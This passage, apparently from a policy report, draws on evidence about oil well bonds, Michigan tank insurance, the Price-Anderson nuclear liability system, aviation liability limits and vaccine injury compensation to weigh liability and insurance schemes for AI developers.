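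The main threat to the comparison is that small and large producers may run different kinds of wells. If small firms own more wells that barely break even, a fall in the oil price would cut their production more than that of large firms. Their pollution might fall too, which could be mistaken for an effect of the insurance law. The appendix counts how many firms came up for licence renewal each month. If firms changed their behaviour as their own renewals came due, the oil price would be a poor explanation, because it changes for all firms at once.

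Requiring financial guarantees did not end the problem of abandoned wells. Texas collects these guarantees mainly as bonds, in which an insurer or bank promises to pay the state a fixed amount if the company does not. According to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, the size of a company's bond depends on how many wells it has. That number is a poor guide to what each well will cost to plug. During the coronavirus pandemic, 31 oil companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year, and many more wells were left without an owner able to plug them.

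*Fueling Failure*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, examines the largest American oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020. It finds that the companies had bought $281 million in bonds, less than a fifth of the $1.6 billion they themselves estimated for their environmental liabilities. An outside projection put the cost of cleaning up their more than 57,000 wells as high as $10.3 billion, of which the bonds would have covered under 3 per cent.

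Once a company is bankrupt, the public has few ways to recover the rest. Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026) quotes Kelli Norfleet, a restructuring lawyer, as saying that there often isn't much money left by the time a bankruptcy gets to environmental costs. The Texas law apparently improved behaviour even though the required amounts could fall far short of the damage, perhaps partly because a company had to find an insurer willing to back it.

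### Fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois

The Texas law made firms obtain cover that many had lacked. A 1995 change in Michigan was a narrower test, because petrol stations there already had cover and the change mainly altered how they paid for it.

Petrol stations keep their fuel in underground tanks. Almost all the tanks installed in the United States before 1990 had a single wall of bare steel, which corrodes in damp soil. In the early to mid-1990s, cleaning up a small leak typically cost $60,000 to $100,000, and a large leak could force a town to close its water wells. Many stations were small businesses whose future profits were worth less than a serious clean-up would cost.

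In 1988, the EPA required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Private insurance was expensive and hard to find, so many states set up funds that would pay instead. Owners typically paid the state about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new and double-walled or made of rusting steel. A tax on motor fuel provided most of the funds' money.

The funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 every tank owner in the state needed private insurance. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared the two states to study whether risk-based premiums prevent leaks. They also compared Michigan with Indiana, which kept its fund throughout.

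Private insurers' prices varied widely with a tank's age and construction. In 2004, one large insurer's basic premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10 to 20 per cent. In 1997, a station with three new fibreglass tanks could get cover for $825 to $1,350 a year. For three bare steel tanks from 1975 with no protection against corrosion, one insurer refused cover and two others charged $3,800 and $5,610.

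These differences were large enough to change which investments made financial sense. An owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them now instead of next year. On reasonable assumptions, spending the money a year sooner cost about $2,700, mainly in interest. Under a state fund, the owner would have faced the same cost but saved nothing on cover. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 extra but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in today's money.

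Yin and colleagues followed leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. The table shows the average yearly number of leaks per 100 sites, including sites that had closed. It leaves out 1995 because Michigan changed its system halfway through that year.

| State | Cover after 1995 | Leaks, 1990–94 | Leaks, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | −60.6% |
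| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46.2% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49.0% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's annual rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's original rate. Across roughly 26,000 sites, that meant about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, Michigan avoided around $400 million in clean-up costs.

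The estimate depends on how Michigan's leak rate would have changed without private insurance. Yin and colleagues assume it would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as in Illinois. If it would instead have fallen by the same percentage, to about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites, then private insurance prevented roughly 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect, worth about $250 million.

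#### How owners prevented the leaks

The effect of private insurance did not come from driving more stations out of business. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still active fell from 90 to 34 per cent in Michigan and from 88 to 31 per cent in Illinois. An extra $1,000 to $3,000 a year for insurance was too little to close most stations, which cost at least $100,000 to set up.

About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that operated throughout the period. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. The Michigan stations also cut the number of tanks they used by 16 per cent, while the number in Illinois hardly changed. Tanks more than 20 years old became more common at stations in Illinois but not in Michigan. Yin and colleagues had no direct records of spending on maintenance or corrosion protection, but these changes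 suggest that owners responded to the higher premiums on old tanks.

The other half came from sites that eventually closed. In Michigan, these had leaked about 1.7 times as often as the closing sites in Illinois even before 1995, so private insurance did not create that difference. Michigan's leakiest sites seem to have begun closing faster. In Illinois, many owners waited until the federal deadline and closed their sites in 1999. Michigan had no such wave of closures, which suggests that its owners had already closed or upgraded their old tanks.

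#### Whether the new premiums caused the fall

Owners in every state had to have cover, so it is hard to explain the results by saying that careless owners chose one kind of insurance and careful owners another. Congress also did not change victims' right to sue. The comparison is therefore unusually close to a test of a risk-based premium against a flat one.

It isn't a perfect test of that difference. Michigan's owners had to pay more on average, not just according to risk, and private insurers could refuse to cover bad tanks. State funds were supposed to require owners to meet federal technical standards, but an EPA official told Yin and colleagues that administrators sometimes paid owners who didn't. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from insurers enforcing standards that the state had not always enforced.

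Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues cannot rule this out but think it unlikely. Failing to report a suspected leak could cost an owner $11,000 a day, and insurers could cancel the cover of owners who concealed leaks. Buyers usually tested the soil before purchasing a station, and regulators required an inspection whenever an owner removed a tank, so an owner who hid a leak would probably have been caught eventually and had to pay for it.

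A rush of late claims could have inflated the leak rate before the change. The legislature voted to close the fund in 1994, so owners had a reason to look for old leaks while the state would still pay to clean them up. But such a rush would not easily explain why Michigan's rate was already consistently above that of Illinois from 1990, or why it stayed low for eight years after the change.

The study's main weakness is that only one state changed its system. The published margins of error account for mistakes in the records, but not for the possibility that something else happened in Michigan around 1995. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve as the federal deadline approached. Yin and colleagues call for others to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds. Until then, the result is strong evidence that risk-based premiums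 can reduce accidents, but the size of the reduction is less certain.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

In Michigan, tank leaks happened every year, engineers understood corrosion, and insurers could find out a tank's age and material without trusting the owner. Some AI losses may become similarly well understood. If thousands of businesses use AI agents to handle refunds, insurers could learn which safeguards reduce mistakes and charge less to firms that use them. The Michigan evidence suggests that such discounts could change behaviour even if they are only a few thousand dollars a year, provided they exceed the cost of acting sooner.

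Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems helping to cause blackouts or epidemics, so an insurer would have little data on how much each safeguard reduced the chance of a disaster. The insurer might reward a safeguard that is easy to count and overlook one that matters more.

Insurance against rare disasters can be hard to get even when cover for smaller risks is available. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* recounts that by 1983, at least a dozen insurers offered pollution cover in the United States, and more than 40 had formed a pool to share the risk. By the end of 1984, after London reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) withdrew, only about eight insurers remained worldwide. Most covered small sites such as petrol stations and dry cleaners, and only two would insure sites such as chemical plants, where a catastrophe was most likely. If a law required AI developers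 to insure against catastrophes, they could face the same shortage, and then either they would have to stop work or the government would have to provide the cover. If the government charged every developer the same price, it would recreate the incentives of the Michigan fund.

The amount of cover matters too. A $1 million policy could pay for an average tank leak eight times over, whereas the bankrupt oil companies' bonds covered only a small part of their expected clean-up costs. A policy like the tank owners' could be enough for almost any ordinary claim against a start-up that sells an AI tool to law firms or shops. But if a leading developer caused a bad enough accident, even a policy worth billions might, like the oil companies' bonds, cover only a small part of the cost.

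Leading developers are much richer than the firms in these studies, but they too could cause harm that far exceeds the value of what they own. A developer worth $500 billion that could cause $5 trillion of harm is in the same position as a driller worth $500,000 that could cause $5 million of harm.

When small oil producers in Texas cut back, larger and cleaner ones took over most of their production. That solution is less available for the largest AI developers, because if they could not obtain enough cover for their most dangerous work, there might be no richer firm to take it over. Lawmakers would then have to persuade them to make the work safer or accept that it might stop.

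Smaller AI firms are more like the firms in these studies. A large developer worried about strict liability could license its model to a small company for a risky use, much as Allied handed over Kepone production. The spill data suggest that strict liability alone may do little to make the small company careful. Keeping the developer liable as well would discourage the transfer, because the developer would still have to pay if the small company could not.

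## Nuclear power: capped liability and pooled insurance

The Price-Anderson Act is the American law that determines who compensates the public after a nuclear accident. Congress passed it in 1957, when power companies were considering a technology that could cause more harm than any of them could pay for or any insurer would cover. The Act requires reactor operators to buy insurance, makes all of them contribute if that insurance runs out, and caps what the industry must pay for one accident. Several proposals for AI liability copy parts of this design.

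### Why companies wanted a law

In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to possess and use substantial amounts of nuclear fuel, but they were slow to invest. A 2021 report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes the lack of insurance as a significant obstacle (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*). Insurers could offer at most $60 million per accident, or about $546 million in 2019 prices. A severe accident would have exceeded that, leaving the companies to pay the rest.

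Equipment makers and power companies both told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry without a limit on liability. They stood to gain from a limit, but the shortage of insurance was real.

The original Act capped total liability at $560 million. Insurers paid the first $60 million of claims, and the federal government paid the next $500 million.

In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's share with the industry's own money. Every operator of a large reactor had to promise up to $5 million per reactor towards an accident at any plant in the country. By November 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so the operators' promises came to $400 million. Together with $160 million of insurance, this matched the original cap, and the government no longer had to cover large reactors.

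Congress has since raised the promised amount many times over. It has also kept renewing the Act. The most recent renewal, in 2024, moved the expiry date from 2025 to the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024). The NRC had recommended only ten more years, so that Congress could reconsider the law as new kinds of reactors came into use.

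### How a claim works

If a faulty valve contributes to a release of radiation, the company that made it may be legally responsible, but the operator's insurance covers anyone who is liable for the accident. This arrangement, which lawyers call channelling, lets victims claim from the operator without working out which supplier made the mistake. It also saves insurers from selling dozens of suppliers separate policies for the same accident, which would use up the limited cover they can offer. The drawback is that the valve maker does not pay the public for a bad valve, so the operator has to make sure the valves are good.

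Whether victims have to prove carelessness depends on how serious the accident is. Ordinary state law applies unless the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which requires severe consequences outside the plant. The operator then loses most of its legal defences, and victims have to show only that they suffered injury or damage, what it cost them, and that the released radioactive material caused it. Congress added this form of strict liability in 1966 because many states did not apply it to nuclear accidents. Causation can still be hard to prove, since a cancer that appears decades later may have another cause.

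The money comes in two layers. Operators must first buy as much private insurance as the market offers on reasonable terms. That amount is currently $500 million per site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. A site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year.

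If claims exceed $500 million, all operators share the excess, up to about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme. Until an accident happens, they pay only a small administrative charge for this second layer. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that the two layers together provide $15.5 billion. A 5 per cent surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion.

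The table applies these rules to accidents of three sizes.

| Claims | Insurers pay | All operators pay | Cost per reactor | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $5.3m | $0 |
| $10bn | $0.5bn | $9.5bn | $100m | $0 |
| $100bn | $0.5bn | $15.8bn | $165.9m | $83.7bn |

An operator with one reactor pays the same amount whether the accident happened at its own plant or at another operator's. If its carelessness caused $10 billion of harm, it would pay the public $100 million, or 1 per cent of the harm. The Act is therefore much better at compensating victims than at making the responsible company pay.

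Victims might also have to wait for compensation, because Congress limits what an operator must pay in any one year. In 2020 the limit was about $20.5 million per reactor. At that rate, operators would need about five years to pay their shares of a $10 billion accident. Arceneaux and colleagues examined several operators' finances and found that they could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year. Above that, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay.

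After a $100 billion accident, a federal court would have to approve a plan that sets which claims are paid first. Congress has committed to considering further relief but has not promised any amount. Without that relief, victims would receive about 16 cents for each dollar they lost.

Such an accident is possible. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage. Operators of American plants have estimated in their own risk studies that the most extreme accident would cost between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion outside the plant. The two layers would easily cover the lower figure but less than a third of the higher one.

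### What happened after Three Mile Island

The worst nuclear accident in the United States happened in 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. When the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, the insurers advanced money for living expenses. They later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In total, the insurers paid about $71 million, including $29 million for legal and other expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

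The first layer covered all of this, and no American accident has drawn on the second. The insurance market also survived. After the accident, the pool raised the cover it offered from $140 million to $160 million and increased its prices only modestly. By contrast, most pollution insurers left the market within a few years in the 1980s.

Three Mile Island showed that the system could pay modest claims quickly. It is weaker evidence that the system prevents accidents, because the public's claims were a small part of the accident's total cost. Cleaning up the damaged reactor took about 12 years and cost roughly $973 million, nearly 14 times as much as the claims. Even with no liability to the public, an operator would have had a strong financial reason to avoid losing its plant.

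An accident can destroy a reactor operator's own plant, which gives the operator a reason to be careful that AI developers lack. If a model helps someone shut down a hospital network, the developer's reputation may suffer, but its data centres will still work. An AI liability law would have to supply much of the missing incentive.

### What the insurers look for

American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. It charges more for large reactors and for those near many people or expensive property. It then adjusts the premium for each plant's operating record, including radiation releases and problems with the regulator.

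These adjustments involve little money. In 2019, the average premium for a site with one reactor was $987,000, so even doubling it would have cost the operator about $1 million a year. In Michigan, a few thousand dollars could change a petrol station's decision to replace a tank, but a nuclear operator is unlikely to redesign its safety systems to save a few hundred thousand. Losing cover would matter more, because financial protection is a condition of a reactor's licence.

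The pool also keeps about three-quarters of each premium in a reserve for claims and returns part of it ten years later. In 2018, operators got back $53 million, or 92 per cent of what they had paid into the reserve in 2008. But the refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so each operator has a small financial stake in everyone's safety but gains hardly anything extra by improving its own.

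Inspectors may also concentrate on the wrong risk. Forbes (1980), who worked for American Nuclear Insurers, explained that the insurance was originally meant for major accidents, but that claims over workers' routine exposure to radiation were becoming a more realistic source of loss. Insurers have reason to watch for the claims they expect to pay, so an AI insurer might spend more time on copyright claims or faulty refunds than on the small chance of a catastrophe.

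A policy limit also weakens the insurer's incentive to make disasters less severe. The nuclear pool pays the same $500 million whether an accident causes $1 billion of harm or $100 billion. It gains from precautions that make accidents less likely, but not from emergency measures that reduce the harm from $100 billion to $1 billion.

### Operators inspecting one another

After Three Mile Island, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread good practice. Its inspectors include experienced industry staff, who are harder to fool than outsiders.

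Accounts differ on why the operators did this. Claims Journal (2010) traces INPO to a recommendation by a presidential panel. Devanney, a blogger highly critical of the NRC, instead credits the Price-Anderson Act. In his view, the accident made operators realise they were insuring one another.

The dates and amounts do not fit Devanney's explanation well. Operators had shared liability since 1975 without creating anything like INPO, and in 1979 the most they could owe was $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere. They had more to fear from a public that turned against nuclear power or a regulator that imposed expensive new rules on every plant. Trout gives both as reasons for INPO's success, along with peer pressure.

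Insurance helped make INPO membership hard to refuse. After the accident, the NRC began requiring operators to insure the cost of stabilising and cleaning up their own sites, and the minimum cover is now $1.06 billion. The only insurer currently providing this cover is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the power companies, and it requires its members to join INPO.

NEIL's members have a financial stake in one another's plants because the mutual can charge each of them up to ten times its annual premium after a large loss. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited* reports that it has never done so. In 2019, NEIL also carried about 27 per cent of the liability risk on American Nuclear Insurers' policies.

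INPO's ratings of individual plants may also affect premiums, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the membership rule. Arceneaux and colleagues' list of pricing factors for liability insurance includes a plant's regulatory performance but not its INPO rating. Any discounts NEIL gives for good ratings could matter more, because its policies cover the plant itself.

INPO's strongest sanction, which does not involve insurance, is to take its warnings to a company's board and the NRC. Trout recounts a case in which INPO did this after a power company had ignored its warnings, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The NRC could have closed the plant, which INPO had no power to do.

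This makes it hard to tell how much safety came from INPO and how much from the regulator. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010) reports that INPO's leaders told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety. INPO's leaders were not neutral, and the NRC had also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes the pool's own inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO.

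Yin and colleagues could compare Michigan's petrol stations with those in Illinois because only Michigan had changed its insurance system. There is no similar group of American reactors that the NRC licensed but INPO did not inspect. The history shows that insurance can push companies to accept peer inspections, but nobody can say how many accidents those inspections prevented.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

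Critics of the Act argue that it gives operators free insurance. Operators don't pay for harm above the cap, so victims or taxpayers must. The yearly value of this benefit is the chance each year of an accident whose harm exceeds the cap, multiplied by the average amount of harm above the cap in such accidents.

In a well-known 1990 estimate, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy from the liability cap at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised the industry's contribution in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected a mistake in the method, which reduced the second figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

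A rough calculation shows why estimates of the subsidy vary so much. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5 per cent chance of core damage over ten years. If that applies to the whole American fleet of 94 reactors, the chance is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor per year. If every such accident caused $56.8 billion of harm, about $40.5 billion would be above the cap, and the subsidy would be worth about $2.2 million per reactor per year. But the core damage at Three Mile Island led to only $71 million in claims and expenses. If only one accident in ten was as costly as $56.8 billion, the subsidy would fall to about $220,000. If that one accident was instead as costly as Fukushima, the subsidy would be about $1 million.

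The Act has cost the public almost nothing, as its defenders point out. But it still gives the nuclear industry something valuable, just as free fire insurance benefits a homeowner whose house never burns down.

A better defence is Trout's point that bankruptcy would limit payment anyway. Suppose an operator worth $5 billion causes $10 billion of harm. With unlimited liability and no insurance, its victims could collect only half their losses. Under the Act, they could collect everything, because other operators would contribute. For accidents of this size, the capped system makes the industry pay more.

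However, the Act makes the responsible operator pay much less. Without the Act, that company could lose the whole $5 billion, but under it the company pays $100 million for each reactor it owns, plus whatever it loses at its own plant. The need for a shared fund does not justify capping the liability of the company at fault, because Congress could have kept the fund and still let victims sue that company for anything the fund did not cover.

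### A nuclear-style law for AI developers

Trout's proposal for AI, capped strict liability with compulsory insurance, follows the nuclear design closely. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid.

The developer's liability would also be exclusive, so the victims of a blackout could not sue the company that deployed the model. This would simplify claims but weaken the deployer's reason to check the model's work. A power company that let an AI agent control its equipment would still bear its own losses, but the developer would pay for everyone else's.

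Trout argues that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would probably make developers do less work rather than take more care. Even a much lower cap would be hard to insure. After more than 60 years of experience, the nuclear pool offers $500 million per site, and the whole Price-Anderson system provides only about a twelfth of $200 billion. Some have suggested raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme like Price-Anderson but introduce it in stages.

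Under Trout's basic plan, a commercial pool would pay for developers' accidents, so rival developers would have no new reason to monitor one another. He expects the insurers to do the monitoring. If the insurers had to combine to offer enough cover, they would not have to worry about competitors copying their safety research or winning customers with laxer rules. Trout also suggests that developers could form a mutual like NEIL. Members would then have a reason to inspect one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents.

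### A fee for each training run

Some AI disasters could be too large for any insurance pool to cover. For these, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run. The fee would reflect the expected harm, so developers would pay for the risk even if nobody could make them pay after a disaster.

The government would estimate how much harm various disasters would cause, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely those disasters were. If the experts gave a model a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, for instance, the developer might pay $100 million.

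To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect enough others to do the same. Because developers would still want lower fees, Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee.

He criticises the fees that nuclear operators used to pay for government cover, which depended on a plant's maximum power. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running the reactor more safely. His own plan has a similar weakness because it bases the fee on effective compute, the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Two developers with equally large models could owe the same fee even if one had tested its model much more thoroughly. Better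 testing might persuade the experts that such models were safer in general, but that would lower the other developer's fee too.

The survey would reward developers for knowing about the dangers of rival models, but not for helping to make those models safer. If a developer's answers affected only its competitors' fees, it might even exaggerate the dangers. Trout hopes that large rewards and a majority of independent experts would outweigh the motive to exaggerate. Even an accurate estimate of a rival's risk is much less useful than an INPO inspection that identifies what the rival needs to fix.

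Part of the fee income would go to safety research, and the government would add more money to projects that several developers support. Under the standard version of this method, a project would receive $16 million if four firms gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if a single firm gave $4 million. This would help pay for research that protects the whole industry.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman's plan to share unpaid damages among the leading developers gives them the most direct reason to monitor one another. He bases it on state funds that protect the customers of bankrupt insurers. In the plan's simplest form, the responsible firm would have to spend everything it had before the others paid anything, which gives it a stronger incentive to avoid causing damage than a reactor operator has under Price-Anderson.

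Friedman would also make riskier firms pay a larger share of a rival's unpaid damages. He suggests measuring risk by computing power, model size and AI revenue. Like Trout's fee, this formula would reward a developer for being small but not for testing more.

A firm has more reason to pay for reducing a shared risk when fewer firms share the bill. Suppose one developer has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm beyond what it can pay. If 95 other firms split the bill equally, each would expect to pay about $5.3 million a year. If only four did, each would expect to pay $125 million. An inspection programme that cost $20 million a year and halved the risk would save each of the four $62.5 million, so any of them would gain even if it paid for the whole programme. With 95 firms, each would save only $2.6 million, so they would have to organise a joint programme.

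The members of a small group might themselves be unable to pay, however. Each of the four would owe $25 billion, probably just as the disaster was causing investors to pull out of the whole industry.

Reactor operators also had less to lose by letting one another inspect their plants. Many sold electricity in separate regions, so they could show their mistakes to other companies without losing customers to them. The leading AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and their test results may reveal trade secrets. Friedman suggests agreements on safety practices, with outside auditors and an exemption from competition law. Auditors could protect secrets better than rivals could, but their audits would resemble the nuclear insurers' inspections more than operators' inspections of one another.

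Even a developer that found a serious danger in a rival's model might struggle to get it fixed. If a nuclear plant ignored INPO's warning, INPO could go to an agency with the power to shut the plant down. No US agency licenses AI models in that way. The developer could warn the rival's board or the public, but either might suspect it of trying to slow a competitor.

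## Private aircraft, vaccines and medical implants: what liability did to supply and safety

Liability can also do harm. A maker that expects to pay more in damages and legal fees than a product earns may stop selling it, and users may take less care if they expect the maker to pay for their accidents. In the 1980s and 1990s, American makers of small aircraft, vaccines and medical implants complained to Congress that lawsuits were driving them or their suppliers out of the market, and in each case Congress restricted the right to sue.

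### Small aircraft

Sales of general aviation aircraft (civil aircraft other than airliners) in the United States fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Rodriguez reports in *Tort Reform & GARA* that the industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992.

Planes last for decades, and accident victims could sue a manufacturer over any plane it had ever built. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, then spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits, at least one of which concerned a 47-year-old plane. Its rival Beech studied 203 crashes and reported that none resulted from a defect in design or manufacture. Beech won most of the cases that followed, but spent an average of $530,000 defending each one. By one estimate, such costs added $70,000 to $100,000 to the price of a new plane.

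Many of these figures come from manufacturers who were asking Congress for protection, and a congressional committee acknowledged that other factors had also reduced sales. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, nevertheless blame liability for a 90 per cent fall in sales of new planes. Owners kept flying old ones, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to fly home-built planes, which crash more often. The actual accident rate fell by 30 per cent between 1981 and 1994, so they must mean that it would otherwise have fallen further.

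The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* bars most lawsuits against the manufacturer of a small plane once the plane is more than 18 years old. Each replacement part has its own 18-year limit. The Act still allows claims by people who were not aboard, claims by patients on emergency medical flights, and claims under a written warranty. It also allows a claim if the manufacturer knowingly hid relevant information from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Cessna and Beech resumed production soon afterwards, and Piper, the third big manufacturer, returned after a bankruptcy.

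#### What happened when owners lost the right to sue

A change in liability usually affects both makers and users. If makers pay less for accidents, they may build less safe products while users become more careful, so the two effects are hard to separate using the number of accidents alone. But when a plane reaches 18 years old, its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer, which can't redesign a plane it has already sold. A change in accidents at that age is therefore more likely to reflect users' behavior.

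Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cut-off to measure how the right to sue affects owners and pilots. Tabarrok reports in a summary on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent when manufacturers' liability ended.

An earlier draft, Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), explains the method in detail. It follows a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 and controls for each plane's model, age, year of manufacture and type of owner. After the law took effect, planes more than 18 years old became about 11 per cent less likely to have an accident, compared with younger planes, or roughly eight fewer accidents a year for every 10,000 planes.

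Helland and Tabarrok found almost the same effect when they looked only at models with planes that turned 18 after 1994. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 suggested a fall of about 15 per cent, but that could be due to chance.

Pilots responded to losing the right to sue partly by flying less, even though they were already risking their own lives. Owners retired old planes sooner, and the draft estimates that the share of flying done at night fell by two-thirds, although its flight survey covers only two years after the change. Because the study measures accidents per plane, keeping a plane in its hangar counts as a safety improvement even if its owner gives up valuable trips.

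Pilots also seem to have taken more precautions when manufacturers were not liable. Their habits are recorded only in accident reports, which are likely to include too many careless pilots. Helland and Tabarrok therefore focused on accidents that the authorities blamed entirely on the weather, since these should involve more typical pilots. In these accidents, planes without manufacturer liability were more likely to have been inspected recently, and their pilots were more likely to have filed a flight plan and fastened their seat belts.

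The evidence on serious accidents is weaker. In the draft, only minor accidents declined, and by nearly 100 per cent, a drop Helland and Tabarrok considered too large to be believable. In Tabarrok's summary of the published version, both minor and major accidents declined where mechanical failure was not involved, which is where pilots can do most to prevent them.

However, the extra care may be a result of liability rather than evidence that liability is harmful. According to AVweb's *GARA*, the Act shifted much of the liability to pilots, mechanics, owners and makers of parts. A passenger who can no longer sue Cessna may sue the pilot instead. If fear of such lawsuits made pilots more careful, the study is partly evidence that liability encourages care in whoever bears it. Tabarrok makes a similar point, arguing that pilots and owners could prevent accidents more cheaply than manufacturers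 could.

The study also can't show whether manufacturers now design new planes less carefully. Any such effect is probably small, because a company earning 5 per cent interest needs to set aside only 38 cents today to pay a dollar in 20 years. Helland and Tabarrok warn against applying their results too widely, because aviation is heavily regulated and its customers are well informed about safety.

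Congress provided no fund for people who lost their claims. A passenger hurt in a 20-year-old plane may be able to sue only a pilot or mechanic who cannot pay, and *A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* (2008) describes the frustration the Act has caused accident victims. But people on the ground kept their right to sue. An AI law could similarly reduce the claims of careless users without affecting those of bystanders. An accountant who relied on an AI tool without checking its sums could claim less, while a patient in a hospital that attackers shut down with a model's help would keep the same rights.

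A time limit on liability makes less sense for many AI models than for planes. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still change it or switch it off years after release. The case for a limit is stronger when users have downloaded the model, because the developer can no longer repair those copies.

### Childhood vaccines

A private flight mostly benefits the people on the plane, while a vaccine also protects people who never receive it, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect others. If liability drives a vaccine off the market, those people lose that protection too.

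In the early 1980s, American parents began to blame the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for brain damage in their children. The Supreme Court recounted the history in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Families filed nine lawsuits against the manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine. The price of a dose rose from well under a dollar early in the decade to about $11 in 1986, and Lederle attributed most of the increase to liability.

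Later research has mostly failed to confirm that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage. The vaccine's price may therefore have included the cost of harm it did not cause, as well as legal costs.

Even accurate liability can reduce the supply of a vaccine too far, because the maker pays for the injuries it causes but isn't paid for all the benefit it provides. In a made-up example, a dose costs $2 to make, causes $9 of expected injury, and is worth $8 to the family that buys it and $15 to everyone else. The total benefit of $23 is more than double the total cost of $11, but the family won't pay $11 for something worth $8 to it. The government could correct this by paying $3 or more towards each dose, without taking away anyone's right to sue.

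#### A fund instead of a lawsuit

Congress chose a different solution in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains, an injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services instead of suing the manufacturer. Officials called special masters decide the case, and the petitioner does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

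An official table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If a petitioner's injury matches the table, the government must pay unless it can show that something else caused the injury. For any other injury, the petitioner must prove that the vaccine was responsible.

Anyone seeking more than $1,000 for a vaccine injury must first file a claim with the federal compensation programme. A petitioner may reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but only on narrow grounds. For example, families can sue over a contaminated batch, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz* that they cannot argue that a better design would have avoided the injury.

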